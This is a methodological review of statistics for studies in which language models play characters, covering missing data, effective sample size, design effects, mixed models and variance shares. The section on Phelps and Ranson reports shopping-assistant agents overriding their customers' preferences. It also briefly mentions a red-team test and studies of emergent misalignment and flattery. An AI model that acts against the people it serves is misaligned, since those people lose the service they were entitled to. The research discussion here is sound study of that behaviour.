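This would do little harm if the missing games were a random tenth of the total. But a model with safety training may be most likely to refuse when its character is about to do something nasty. Suppose a character would defect throughout 60 of 100 games and cooperate throughout the other 40, but the model refuses to play 20 of the 60. The character then cooperates in 50% of the remaining 80 games, although its true rate is 40%.

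Each group in Phelps and Russell's study should have had 6,480 games, but some groups were missing far more than others. To see how much the missing games could matter, one can recalculate each group's mean twice, first as if the character had defected throughout every missing game and then as if it had cooperated throughout.

| Group | Games missing | Mean in the valid games | Lowest possible mean | Highest possible mean |
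|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 7.2% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Cooperative | 4.4% | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Control | 14.8% | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Selfish | 9.9% | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Competitive | 13.9% | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

The altruistic and cooperative groups cooperate more than the selfish and competitive ones, whatever happened in the missing games. The order within each pair is less certain. For example, the competitive group could have cooperated more than the selfish group if it would have cooperated in most of its missing games. The ranges rest on extreme assumptions, and the true rates probably lie well inside them, but we can't tell where from the valid games alone.

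The control group had the most missing games, although its prompts contain nothing objectionable. This was also true in the Dictator Game, where 9.3% of the control games were missing and no other group lost more than 2.1%. Perhaps GPT-3.5 more often objected that it was an AI and could not have an investment partner when the prompt gave it no person to play. If so, the control results describe the default assistant only in conversations where it went along with the pretence, which is another reason for caution about the "default".

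Researchers can limit the problem by counting refusals separately from garbled answers and reporting both for each character. A refusal is also a result, since it shows that the model would not play that character in that situation. Asking again until the character gives a valid answer fills the gap in the data but keeps the bias, because the answers still come only from conversations in which the model played the character.

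### Two characters and 960 trials

*Of Models and Tin Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) used far fewer characters. It studied the *principal-agent problem*, which arises when someone (the agent) acts on behalf of someone else (the principal) but has different interests and information. Phelps and Ranson had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 play a shopping assistant that served both a customer and a company with conflicting interests.

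The first character represented OpenAI and followed its ethical guidelines. Its customer wanted to rent a Nazi propaganda film but would settle for a romantic comedy, and the shop had one of each. The second character represented the oil company Shell and was prompted to be a climate sceptic committed to maximising Shell's profits. Its customer cared about the environment and preferred an electric car but would accept other vehicles. The choice was between a Tesla and a petrol-driven Porsche.

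Phelps and Ranson also varied who would see the assistant's explanation of its choice (the customer, the company, both or neither). They ran each character 30 times in every combination of these four conditions, the two models and two temperatures (0.2 and 0.6), for a total of 480 trials per character.

The OpenAI character chose the romantic comedy every time. Phelps and Ranson report this for "all 480 cases", but the counts in their results add up to 472, and the eight missing trials are all from GPT-3.5. Because the choice never varied, the results for this character show no difference between the two models or between the four conditions. It is also doubtful that the assistant overrode its customer, because the customer had named a romantic comedy as an acceptable second choice.

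The contrast between the models comes entirely from the Shell character. With GPT-4, the assistant bought the Porsche in 233 of 240 trials. The seven exceptions all came at the higher temperature, in the condition where nobody would see the explanation. With GPT-3.5, the assistant bought it in 80 of 117 valid trials (68%) when Shell would see the explanation, but in only 2 of 92 when Shell would not.

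Refusals can't explain the difference, even though they fall mostly on one side of the comparison. All 31 of this character's missing trials come from GPT-3.5, and 28 of them are from the conditions in which Shell would not see the explanation. If the assistant had bought the Porsche in all 28 of those trials and the Tesla in the other three, the rates would be 25% when Shell could not see the explanation and 67% when it could, which is still a large difference.

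Phelps and Ranson's headline conclusion is that agents based on both models override their principals' objectives, with GPT-3.5 responding in a more nuanced way to who has the information and GPT-4 "more rigid in adhering to its prior alignment". At the level the design supports, the claim would read roughly as follows:

When GPT-4 played a shopping assistant instructed to promote Shell's interests, the assistant went against its customer's preference in 97% of trials at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.6. When GPT-3.5 Turbo played the same role, the assistant did so in 68% of valid trials if Shell would see its explanation and in 2% if Shell would not.

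The rewritten claim is about one character and leaves out "prior alignment", meaning the values that training gives a model. The Shell character got its values from the prompt, which Phelps and Ranson used as a stand-in for training. GPT-4's rigidity may therefore mean only that it followed a long and forceful role description more closely than GPT-3.5 did. That wouldn't be evidence of how firmly either model keeps the values it got from training.

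Comparing the two characters doesn't help much either, because they differ in almost every way, including the company, the length of the description, the product and the moral seriousness of the customer's request. Any one of these differences could explain why the Shell character behaved differently from the OpenAI character.

Phelps and Ranson could have tested more characters without running more trials. Four information conditions, two models and two temperatures make sixteen combinations, so 960 trials would have been enough to run sixty characters once in each combination. The sixty could have represented charities, trade unions and supermarkets as well as oil companies. Phelps and Ranson would have learned less about each character, but they could have said whether GPT-4 was rigid in general or only when it represented Shell.

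### Where to find the characters

Both studies used hand-written characters, a natural choice when a researcher has a particular contrast in mind, because it gives full control over what the prompts mention. Phelps and Russell, for instance, kept the games' payoffs out of their role prompts so that they could reuse the characters in other games. Hand-written characters are well suited to showing that a model can do something, refuting a claim that it never does, and comparing descriptions that differ in one deliberate respect. They can't support a percentage claim about a whole kind of character. Having several people write the prompts independently would add variety, but the result would still depend on who the writers were and what occurred to them.

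The alternative is to generate characters at random, for example with a program that fills in a template by drawing an occupation, an age and a temperament from three lists. Because every combination has a known chance of selection, results from a few hundred characters generalise to the full set, just as results from Phelps and Russell's 30 formats generalise to all 216. The main drawback is that drawing each trait separately produces some implausible people. If 5% of a population are teenagers and 2% have a doctorate, independent draws will make one character in a thousand a teenager with a doctorate. *The Personality Trap* (2026), a study of how models invent personas, cites earlier evidence that such "incongruous personas" can systematically bias a model's answers.

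Letting a language model write the characters avoids most of the absurdities but introduces the model's biases about what people are typically like. In *The Personality Trap*, researchers gave models only personality test results and had them fill in the rest. The resulting populations were heavily skewed towards young, educated, white, Western and politically progressive people. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that improvised methods of generating personas led to systematic errors in simulated US presidential elections and opinion surveys.

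A larger sample doesn't correct this skew. Li and colleagues have released about a million generated personas, but a million draws from a skewed generator give a very precise answer about the wrong population. They would support a claim about "the characters that this model writes when given this prompt", but few readers want to know about that population. At the least, a study should identify the generator and the prompt. Batzner and colleagues also recommend disclosing which parts of a persona a model wrote and publishing all the personas, not just a few examples.

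They also recommend basing personas on census data or other real records where possible. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) uses this kind of persona, such as a 22-year-old white man from Ohio, and describes an earlier project that built personas for each US state from census data to predict three presidential elections. Drawing whole records keeps each person's age, education and region together, which avoids implausible combinations such as teenage doctors. It also lets a claim cover a definite population of characters whose descriptions match a country's demographic make-up. Results from these characters do not show how the country's real inhabitants would answer.

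A census also lacks information that matters for a study of behaviour. The same 2026 paper distinguishes demographic personas from character personas and individualised ones, and a census supplies only the demographic kind. It records people's ages and occupations but not whether they are ruthless or kind, so researchers couldn't use it to sample altruists. It also contains no robots, oracles or helpful assistants, all of which people ask chat models to play. A realistic character can still be in an unrealistic situation. Batzner and colleagues found that 60% of the studies they reviewed used wholly artificial interactions that were unlikely to resemble how people use language models.

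For a question like Phelps and Russell's, combining these sources would work better than using any one alone. A researcher could draw 90 records from a census, add to each a sentence describing the character as altruistic, picked at random from a long list, and give each character one random format. This would produce 90 different characters, and the result would apply to characters of all ages and occupations described as altruistic in any of the listed ways. Replacing the altruistic sentence with a selfish one would turn the same 90 characters into the comparison group, so differences in age or occupation could not explain the result. The study would need the same number of games as the original.

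## Counting independent observations

If 90 characters each play 72 games, the study has 6,480 results. Some researchers would count 90 participants, as in a study of people. Others object that one network wrote every answer, so the study has a single participant who answered 6,480 times. The choice matters because the standard error of an average, the usual measure of its precision, shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations. Counting 6,480 observations when only 90 are independent makes the standard error about 8.5 times too small.

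### A thousand participants or one

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, made an early case for counting each simulated participant as an observation. They had OpenAI models play people identified only by a title and a surname, such as Ms. Huang and Mr. Wagner. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Across 10,000 pairs of names, a pair that was more likely than average to accept an offer of $2 was also more likely to accept $3. Correlations between acceptance rates for offers from $1 to $4 were above 0.9, so the names made a consistent difference. But the titles may explain much of that difference. Men accepted a $2 offer from a woman 60% of the time, while women accepted the same offer from a man 20% of the time. The 10,000 pairs may therefore behave more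 like four types of pair than 10,000 distinct ones.

Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas*, counted participants in the same way on a larger scale. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at a temperature of 0.7, to repeat 45 experiments from 14 papers in the *Journal of Marketing*. For each experiment, they created as many personas as the original had participants (362 for one on product packaging, for example), with matching characteristics such as age and occupation. Each of the 19,447 personas had its own call to the model. They then ran the same statistical tests as the original papers.

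The experiments had produced 133 findings. A significant finding counted as replicated if the personas showed a significant effect in the same direction, and a null finding counted if the personas also showed no significant effect. By this standard, 84 of 111 main effects replicated (76%), but only 6 of 22 interactions did (27%). Overall, 68% of the findings replicated.

Statistical significance depends on sample size, so matching the original sample sizes makes sense only if a persona provides about as much information as a person. The null findings give some reason to doubt that it does. In 24 cases, the human data gave a p-value above 0.1, and in 14 of these the personas showed a significant effect. Some of the 14 may be real effects that the original studies were too small to detect. But language models tend to give less varied answers than people do, which makes small differences easier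 to detect.

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, argues that analysing a model's responses as if they came from independent participants is *pseudoreplication*, or counting dependent observations as independent. A person who reads 40 sentences in an experiment provides 40 observations but is still one participant, and Lin applies the same reasoning to a model that answers 40 prompts in one session. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) still counts 60 "LLM-participants" per model, although it separately checks how precision depends on the number of participants and the number of trials per participant.

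Lin distinguishes three units to decide what to count. The *unit of observation* is one response to one item in one session. The *experimental unit* is the smallest thing the researcher samples or manipulates independently. It is the model in a comparison of models, the prompt condition in a study that varies the prompt within one model, and the session in a study of repeated runs. The *unit of analysis* is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. Someone who runs each model 20 times and averages the results has 20 observations per model, but the unit of analysis is the model.

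Under these definitions, a study of one model can still have a sample larger than one. Yeykelis and colleagues varied the persona prompt, so the persona is a reasonable experimental unit for a claim about how Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers as personas of that kind. But for a claim about language models in general, they have only one unit, however many personas they create.

### What repeated calls can tell us

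In a later review, *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) accepts that repeated calls with the same prompt, each in a fresh context, may count as "conditionally independent draws" from the range of answers the model can give. But Lin still considers it a mistake to treat those calls as separate participants, because one network with one training history produced them all.

Suppose an experimenter runs the ruthless trader's prompt 1,000 times, each time in a new conversation. The weights, the prompt and the settings fix the probability that the trader cooperates, and each run is an independent observation of that probability. The experimenter can therefore estimate it with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, but the runs don't show how likely the model's other characters are to cooperate.

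For the Ultimatum Game, Aher and colleagues read the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" directly from the model instead of sampling its answers. These probabilities are the proportions that infinitely many runs would give, so we would learn nothing more from repeated runs about the choice at that point in that prompt.

The number of independent observations depends on both the claim and the design:

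| The claim is about | One character run 1,000 times | 1,000 randomly generated characters run once each |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt's answers on this configuration | 1,000 | 1 for each prompt |
| Characters from this generator on this configuration | 1 | 1,000 |
| Language models | 1 | 1 |

The 1,000 in the first column is correct only if no run can affect another. Choices within one conversation can affect each other, so Phelps and Russell analysed whole games rather than the six rounds separately. Lin also warns about software that stores replies. The major providers did not reuse stored replies for identical requests, but researchers' own programs may, which would make the "repeats" copies of the same reply.

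The 1,000 in the second column is correct only if the characters differ from one another. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) simulated survey respondents from four attributes, such as gender, age band, region and education. Because few combinations were possible, 500 respondents had only 57 to 120 distinct prompts between them, and repeats of a prompt gave nearly identical answers.

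Doudkin calculated margins of error with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data and records how much the result varies. Drawing whole prompts gave intervals that were typically 2.27 times as wide as those from drawing individual respondents. Since precision depends on the square root of the sample size, the 500 respondents gave about as much precision as $500/2.27^2$, or 97, independent ones, which is close to the number of distinct prompts.

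Even 1,000 distinct characters support a claim only about the population they came from. Yeykelis and colleagues examined one experiment in which people choosing between two cameras preferred the one its maker had developed with a university. The effect appeared with personas that matched the original sample and with photography experts, but not with personas aged 18 to 22, aged 65 to 80 or from the rural Deep South. Testing ten times as many personas like the original participants would not have revealed these differences between groups.

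The overall replication rate of 68% has the same problem, because the 133 findings come from 14 papers. Findings from one paper often share products, measures and personas, so they are likely to succeed or fail together. The margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way if the findings were independent, but about 13 if differences between papers accounted for a fifth of the variation (an invented figure).

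A published result can also leave its unit unclear. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a safety test in which Anthropic gave Claude 2 a set of 328 prompts and found four cases where a response was more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the rate per prompt runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, but users receive individual responses. One of the four prompts disrupted the model in only about half of the responses sampled for that prompt. Anthropic did not report the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

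### Where the uncertainty in an average comes from

Consider a study with $R$ role prompts, $E$ entities for each role prompt and $K$ repeats for each entity. The entities might be one role in different formats, as in Phelps and Russell's study. If all three levels are random samples, the variance of the overall average is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{RE} + \frac{\sigma_K^2}{REK}$$

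Here $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance between role prompts, $\sigma_E^2$ the variance between entities with the same role prompt, and $\sigma_K^2$ the variance between repeats of one entity. The standard error is the square root of the total. $K$ appears only in the last term, so more repeats reduce only that term.

The next table uses invented standard deviations for a cooperation rate that ranges from 0 to 1. They are 0.1 between role prompts, 0.2 between entities and 0.3 between repeats.

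| Role prompts | Entities per role prompt | Repeats | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 1 | 90 | 0.0691 |
| 3 | 30 | 72 | 6,480 | 0.0616 |
| 3 | 30 | 720 | 64,800 | 0.0615 |
| 30 | 3 | 72 | 6,480 | 0.0281 |
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 90 | 0.0394 |

Increasing the number of responses from 6,480 to 64,800 by adding repeats has almost no effect on the precision of the average. Ninety role prompts run once each give a more precise average than three role prompts with 64,800 responses.

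The first term belongs in the formula only if the claim extends to role prompts outside the study. If the claim covers only these three prompts, the differences between them are part of what the researcher is describing. A claim about models in general would add a fourth term, the variance between models divided by the number of models, which a researcher cannot estimate from one model.

Running a new character from a template takes about as much compute as repeating an old one, so new characters are usually the best use of runs for estimating an average. Repeating at least some characters is still worthwhile, because with one run per character, researchers can't tell whether two characters differ or the model just happened to answer differently.

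### The design effect

Survey statisticians met this problem long before language models, because people in one neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. In 1965, Leslie Kish proposed the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the variance of an estimate under the actual design divided by its variance under simple random sampling. The calculation uses the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variance that lies between groups:

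$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2}$$

In a study of simulated characters, the groups can be entities, with $\sigma_B^2$ as the variance between them and $\sigma_W^2$ as the variance between one entity's responses. With $n$ entities and $m$ responses each, the variance of the average is $\sigma_B^2/n + \sigma_W^2/(nm)$. If all $nm$ responses were independent, it would be $(\sigma_B^2+\sigma_W^2)/(nm)$. Dividing the first expression by the second gives

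$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma data, for example, Phelps and Russell estimated a variance of 0.975 between entities, measured in log-odds. On that scale, the randomness of a single choice has a variance of $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29, so the intraclass correlation is 0.975/(0.975 + 3.29), or about 0.23. There were 450 entities with about 65 valid games each. The design effect is therefore 1 + 64 × 0.23 = 15.7, and the 29,250 games carry about as much information as 1,860 independent ones. Treating all the games as independent would make the standard error of an average about four times too small.

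The effective sample size can exceed the number of entities because many games measure an entity better than one game does. The 450 entities with 65 games each give about the same precision as 1,860 entities with one game each. This figure is approximate because the correlation used, 0.23, is for single choices, and each game combines six of them. A correlation of 0.30 would give about 1,450 entities. The calculation also ignores the grouping of the 450 entities under fifteen role prompts.

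Each entity can contribute at most $1/\rho$ effective observations, however many repeats a researcher runs. At $\rho = 0.23$, that is about 4.3 per entity, or 1,957 for all 450. Ten games per entity would already give about 1,470 of those. The limit can be much lower. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged each item ten times, with intraclass correlations from 0.50 to 0.93, so the ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

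The intraclass correlation depends partly on sampling settings such as temperature. Lowering the temperature usually makes repeats more alike, which raises the correlation and reduces the effective sample size. The average can still become more precise, because there is less noise overall. The effective sample size shows how much the repeats add within one design, but it is a poor way to compare studies run at different temperatures.

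### Comparisons within each entity

The design effect applies to averages and to comparisons between different entities, such as altruists and traders, but not to comparisons between two conditions when every entity takes part in both.

Imagine that a philanthropist cooperates in 80% of rounds with a friendly partner and 60% with a hostile one, while a trader cooperates in 40% and 20%. The two characters are far apart, but the partner makes a difference of 20 points for both. Subtracting one condition from the other within each character removes the gap between them. For $N$ entities with $K$ independent repeats in each condition, the variance of the average difference is

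$$\text{Var}(\bar{d}) = \frac{\tau^2}{N} + \frac{2\sigma_K^2}{NK}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the effect itself from one entity to another. The entities' baselines have dropped out. If the partner has the same effect on everyone, $\tau^2$ is zero and every repeat counts in full.

In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models mention, four models each answered 120 prompts five times. The intraclass correlation within prompts was 0.258, so for estimating an average, the 2,400 responses were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. But all four models answered the same prompts, so differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out when comparing the models. Applying the design effect, the correction for correlation within prompts, to that comparison "would correct in the wrong direction", because it would widen an interval that the shared prompts had narrowed.

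*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and excessive agreement in Google's Gemini models, treated 8,830 responses to 350 prompts as independent in its main analysis. The paper acknowledges that the effective sample size is about 1,716 and that its confidence intervals should be about 2.3 times as wide. That correction suits the average for one generation of models better than the differences between generations, because every generation answered the same prompts. When the researchers compared the three generations prompt by prompt, the differences remained highly statistically significant.

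A within-entity comparison still needs a correction if the effect varies between entities. The correction should use the intraclass correlation of the differences, not of the raw scores. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) does this when comparing two ways of giving feedback on code. It takes the difference between the two for each repeat of a task, then calculates how much of the variance in those differences lies between tasks.

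### Mixed models and averaging

A mixed model can handle both kinds of comparison at once. For entity $i$ in a study with two conditions, it might take the form

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = (\beta_0 + u_i) + (\beta_1 + v_i)\,x$$

where $x$ is 0 in one condition and 1 in the other. The term $u_i$ is the separate baseline from Phelps and Russell's model, known as a *random intercept*. The term $v_i$ is a *random slope*, which lets the condition affect each entity by a different amount. A random intercept is enough when each entity appears in only one condition. If the same entities appear in both and the claim extends to other entities, the model normally needs a random slope as well.

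Each of Phelps and Russell's entities played against all four kinds of partner, so the analysis should have included random slopes. Phelps and Russell tried this, but none of those models converged (the software could not find a stable solution). Their final model has only random intercepts, which amounts to assuming that a change of partner shifts every entity's log-odds equally within a given group and release. If some formats made GPT-3.5 respond less to its partner, the reported standard errors for the partner effects are too small. Because their sample was large, Phelps and Russell required a p-value below 0.0001, which gives some protection but doesn't measure how much the effect varied.

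Questions can be a source of variation too. If 100 characters all answer the same 30 moral questions, each response belongs to both a character and a question. Statisticians call these *crossed* effects, and Lin recommends a mixed model with random intercepts for characters and questions when the questions differ in difficulty. To make a claim about moral questions in general, a researcher needs enough questions as well as enough characters. If the claim is only about those 30 questions, the researcher can treat them as fixed.

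The simplest method is *aggregation*, which replaces all the responses from one unit with their average. Lin considers it a good first choice when the researcher only wants a summary for each unit. Aggregation gives the same answer as a multilevel model if every unit has the same number of responses. It is less suitable when the researcher wants to study the variation between responses, or when the units have very different numbers of valid responses.

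Aggregation also makes it obvious when a study has too few units. Phelps and Russell's altruists cooperated in 67% of rounds, with a standard deviation of 0.37 over 6,012 games. Treating the games as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 68%. Suppose the three altruistic role prompts had averages of 55%, 67% and 79% (invented figures). The interval calculated from those three averages runs from 37% to 97%. A mixed model would not justify the narrower interval, because it would also have to estimate the variation between role prompts from only three examples.

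Averages of grouped responses can still depend on one another. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) studied simulated mental-health patients and averaged its 28,800 responses within each combination of model and demographic group. Treating the responses as interchangeable would have made the standard errors four to seven times too small. But averages from the same model still resembled each other, as did averages for the same demographic group. Allowing for both similarities made the standard errors another 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

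### Eight questions, 5,200 answers

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), a study of the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, provides an extreme case of repetition. One set of tests produced 5,200 answers to eight questions, or 650 per question. Nadaf warns in a statistics appendix that treating the answers as independent would inflate the effective sample size by "more than two orders of magnitude".

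The full factor of 650 would apply if all the variation lay between questions. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the 5,200 answers would be worth about 40 independent ones, so treating them all as independent would still overstate the sample size about 130 times. The average would not change, but the confidence interval would be too narrow. Nadaf points out that this is hard to notice from the results.

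Nadaf therefore calculates a result for each question, then resamples whole questions to get the interval. This shows how the result might change with other questions, but not with retraining. When a result compares separately trained models, Nadaf estimates the variation between training runs and adds it to the interval.

One of Nadaf's own analyses departs from this rule, and the choice of unit changes its conclusion. Nadaf wanted to show that any selective effect in one test was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. The interval ran from −0.33 to 0.14, within that limit, but Nadaf calculated it from 195 rows that came from only 75 prompts. If rows from the same prompt were complete duplicates, the interval would run from about −0.48 to 0.28 and cross the limit. Nadaf therefore concludes only that the test detected no effect, not that any effect must be small.

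## Separating the effect of the role from the effect of the model

Even a very precise average may not show what caused it. Suppose a researcher finds that a philanthropist simulated by GPT-3.5 gives away half her money. Another researcher then tries a newer model with a rewritten prompt, and the philanthropist gives away a third. The drop could come from the new model or the new wording. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) describes the same problem for audits. If the model and the prompt both change, an audit may attribute an effect of the prompt to the model.

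A *crossed* design runs every role on every model in every phrasing, so a difference between two models' averages can't be due to one of them having played greedier characters.

### Crossing the factors

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) used a crossed design with characters who had low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. The researchers described each character in prose, as ratings out of seven, and in a reworded and reordered version of the prose, which made nine prompts. Seven models played each prompt 50 times, and each model also had 50 conversations with no role. Technical failures reduced the planned 3,500 conversations to 3,473. In each conversation, the model described a typical workday and then filled in a 12-item ADHD questionnaire, scored from 0 to 36. All the models ran at their providers' default settings, so each "model" in this study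 is strictly a model combined with those settings.

The score in run $r$, for role $p$ on model $m$ in phrasing $q$, is a sum of effects:

$$Y_{pmqr} = \mu + P_p + M_m + Q_q + (PM)_{pm} + (PQ)_{pq} + (MQ)_{mq} + (PMQ)_{pmq} + \varepsilon_{pmqr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. $P_p$ is how far the average for role $p$ lies from it, and $M_m$ and $Q_q$ are the same for the model and the phrasing. The terms in brackets are *interactions*, which arise when the effect of one factor depends on another, and $\varepsilon$ is the random draw. To calculate the interaction between a model and a prompt, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, subtract from each combination's average what the two separate effects would predict:

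$$I_{mp} = \bar{Y}_{mp} - (\bar{Y}_{m} + \bar{Y}_{p} - \bar{Y})$$

The ADHD scores show how this works. The next table gives the averages for four of the seven models.

| Model | Low | Moderate | High | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4 | 15.7 | 29.4 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.0 | 18.9 | 31.3 | 16.7 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 28.6 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.3 | 17.4 | 25.8 | 15.2 |
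| All seven models | 1.2 | 18.5 | 29.0 | 16.2 |

If the effects of role and model added up, GPT OSS's moderate character would score 17.2 + 18.5 − 16.2 = 19.5. It scored 22.1, so the interaction is +2.6. For the high character, the same sum gives 30.0, but the actual score was 28.6, so the interaction is −1.4. GPT OSS overplays the moderate character and slightly underplays the high one, so no single correction for its tendency to score high would fix both.

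The variance for each term is the average of its squared deviations over all the runs. In a balanced design, these variances add up to the total variance, so each term's share is its variance divided by the total. When some combinations have fewer runs than others, a mixed model estimates the shares.

The design needs at least two runs of each combination. With only one, researchers can't separate the highest-order interaction from random variation between runs. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which crossed 16 models with three prompting strategies, had one observation per combination and so had to report the two as a single term. This combined term can be large. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), two models rewrote complaints in the voices of different personas, once per persona, and the researchers recorded the decisions that followed. Persona effects shared by both rewriting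 models explained 1.58% of the variance within complaints, and differences between the rewriting models explained 47.1%. Another 38.9% fell in a term that combines persona effects specific to one complaint and one rewriting model with random variation in a single rewrite. A second rewrite for each persona would have separated the two.

The researcher also has to decide which factors stand for a larger population. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats phrasings as a random sample, because the claim should extend to other reasonable phrasings, and models as fixed, because researchers usually pick them on purpose. The phrasings must all ask for the same thing, or a difference between two tasks will look like sensitivity to wording. The number of combinations grows quickly, so Messing recommends running a small crossed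 pilot to find which factors matter before spending the rest of the budget.

When another model rates the characters' behaviour, the choice of rater also affects the scores. In a safety benchmark that Messing analysed, differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had three models rate every workday story without seeing the role prompt. Claude's ratings of the moderate characters averaged 17.9, while GPT-5.1's ratings of the same stories averaged 12.0. Because all three raters scored every story, their disagreement couldn't favour one model's characters over another's, as it would have if each model had rated its own.

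### What a share of 0.3% means

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues attribute 92.3% of the variance in the questionnaire scores to the persona, 0.3% to the model, 0.5% to the phrasing and 6.8% to the residual. For the raters' scores, they attribute 89.5% to the persona, 2.6% to the model, 0.6% to the phrasing and 7.2% to the residual. They conclude that "persona expression generalizes across models".

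The role clearly had an enormous effect, and it had one on every model. The 0.3% is much weaker evidence that the choice of model hardly matters, because a share depends on how far apart the designer placed the levels of every factor. If only roles and models vary, the model's share is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_M^2}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models and $\sigma_P^2$ the variance between personas. Let the variance between models be 1. If the variance between personas is 99, the model's share is 1/100, or 1%. If the variance between personas is 1, the share is 1/2, or 50%. Swapping one model for another changes the answers by exactly the same amount in both cases.

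*Stable Personas* is close to the first case. Its low and high characters average 1 and 29 on a scale that ends at 36, and the prompts come close to dictating the answers. A character whose prompt mentions frequent careless mistakes and missed deadlines then fills in a questionnaire about ADHD symptoms. The published averages and standard deviations are enough to repeat the division with fewer characters (leaving out the conversations without a role):

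| Characters in the analysis | Role | Model | Role × model | Phrasing, random draw and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, moderate and high | 94% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Moderate and high | 71% | 4% | 4% | 21% |
| Moderate only | – | 21% | – | 79% |

With only the high character, the model's share would be 48%, more than ten times its share with both characters, even though the models' answers would be the same.

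In the first row, the interaction between role and model is about four times as large as the model's own effect. Gemini separates the low and high characters by 31 points and Llama by 23.5, yet their averages over the three characters differ by only 1.6. The published analysis could not show this because its equation had no interaction terms. Differences between models that varied by character went into the residual, which Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues read mainly as fluctuation between identical conversations.

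In the original units, the moderate character's average runs from 15.7 on Claude to 22.1 on GPT OSS. Researchers asking how a certain sort of character behaves, as Phelps and Russell did, would get noticeably different answers from those two models. The phrasing of the prompt matters about as much. The moderate character scored 15.1 when the prompt used ratings and 21.1 when it used prose, and phrasing explains about 40% of the variance in that character's scores. The high character scored higher with ratings (30.1) than with prose (28.2), so the two differences partly cancelled, and phrasing explains 0.5% of the variance overall. The moderate prompts also may not be quite equivalent, because the ratings version calls the symptoms "mild" and the prose version doesn't use that word.

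A claim that models are interchangeable needs a margin, set in advance, for how much difference is acceptable. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of whether models reinforce users' one-sided attachments to them, set a margin for the influence of its four personas. That influence would count as negligible only if the persona's standard deviation was below 15% of the residual's. The persona accounted for 3.1% of the random-effect variance and the residual for 78.9%, so the ratio of their standard deviations was $\sqrt{3.1/78.9}$, or 19.8%. *CoMPASS* therefore reported a minor influence instead of none, and added that four personas are few to estimate it from. Small influences often look smaller when compared by variance than by standard deviation, which is in the units of the score.

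### Why other studies find a large model share

An overlapping team used a similar design with different patients and got almost the opposite result. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had six models play five patients from published case reports, with three amounts of detail in the prompt and up to 50 runs of each combination. The model explained 49% of the variance in scores on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 6, the patient explained 14%, and the amount of detail explained 1%. The residual variance was 35%.

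The choice of model can matter for ADHD as well as for eating disorders, although it accounted for 0.3% of the variance in the ADHD scores and 49% in the eating disorder scores. With the fullest prompts, the highest- and lowest-scoring models were 1.1 points apart on average for eating disorders, just over 18% of the scale. For the moderate ADHD character, the gap was 6.4 points, just under 18% of its scale. The model's share was much larger for eating disorders because scores varied little between roles. All five characters were ill, and the models scored nearly all of them between 4 and 6, although the real patients' scores ran from 2.64 to 5.25.

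Shares also depend on what the researcher measures. In their study of creative tasks, Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each combination. For the originality of the ideas, the model explained 41% of the variance, the prompt 36%, their interaction 12% and repeated runs 11%. For the number of ideas in the same responses, the prompt's share fell to 4% and the model's rose to 51%. (Only one of the ten prompts assigned a persona, so these figures concern prompts in general.)

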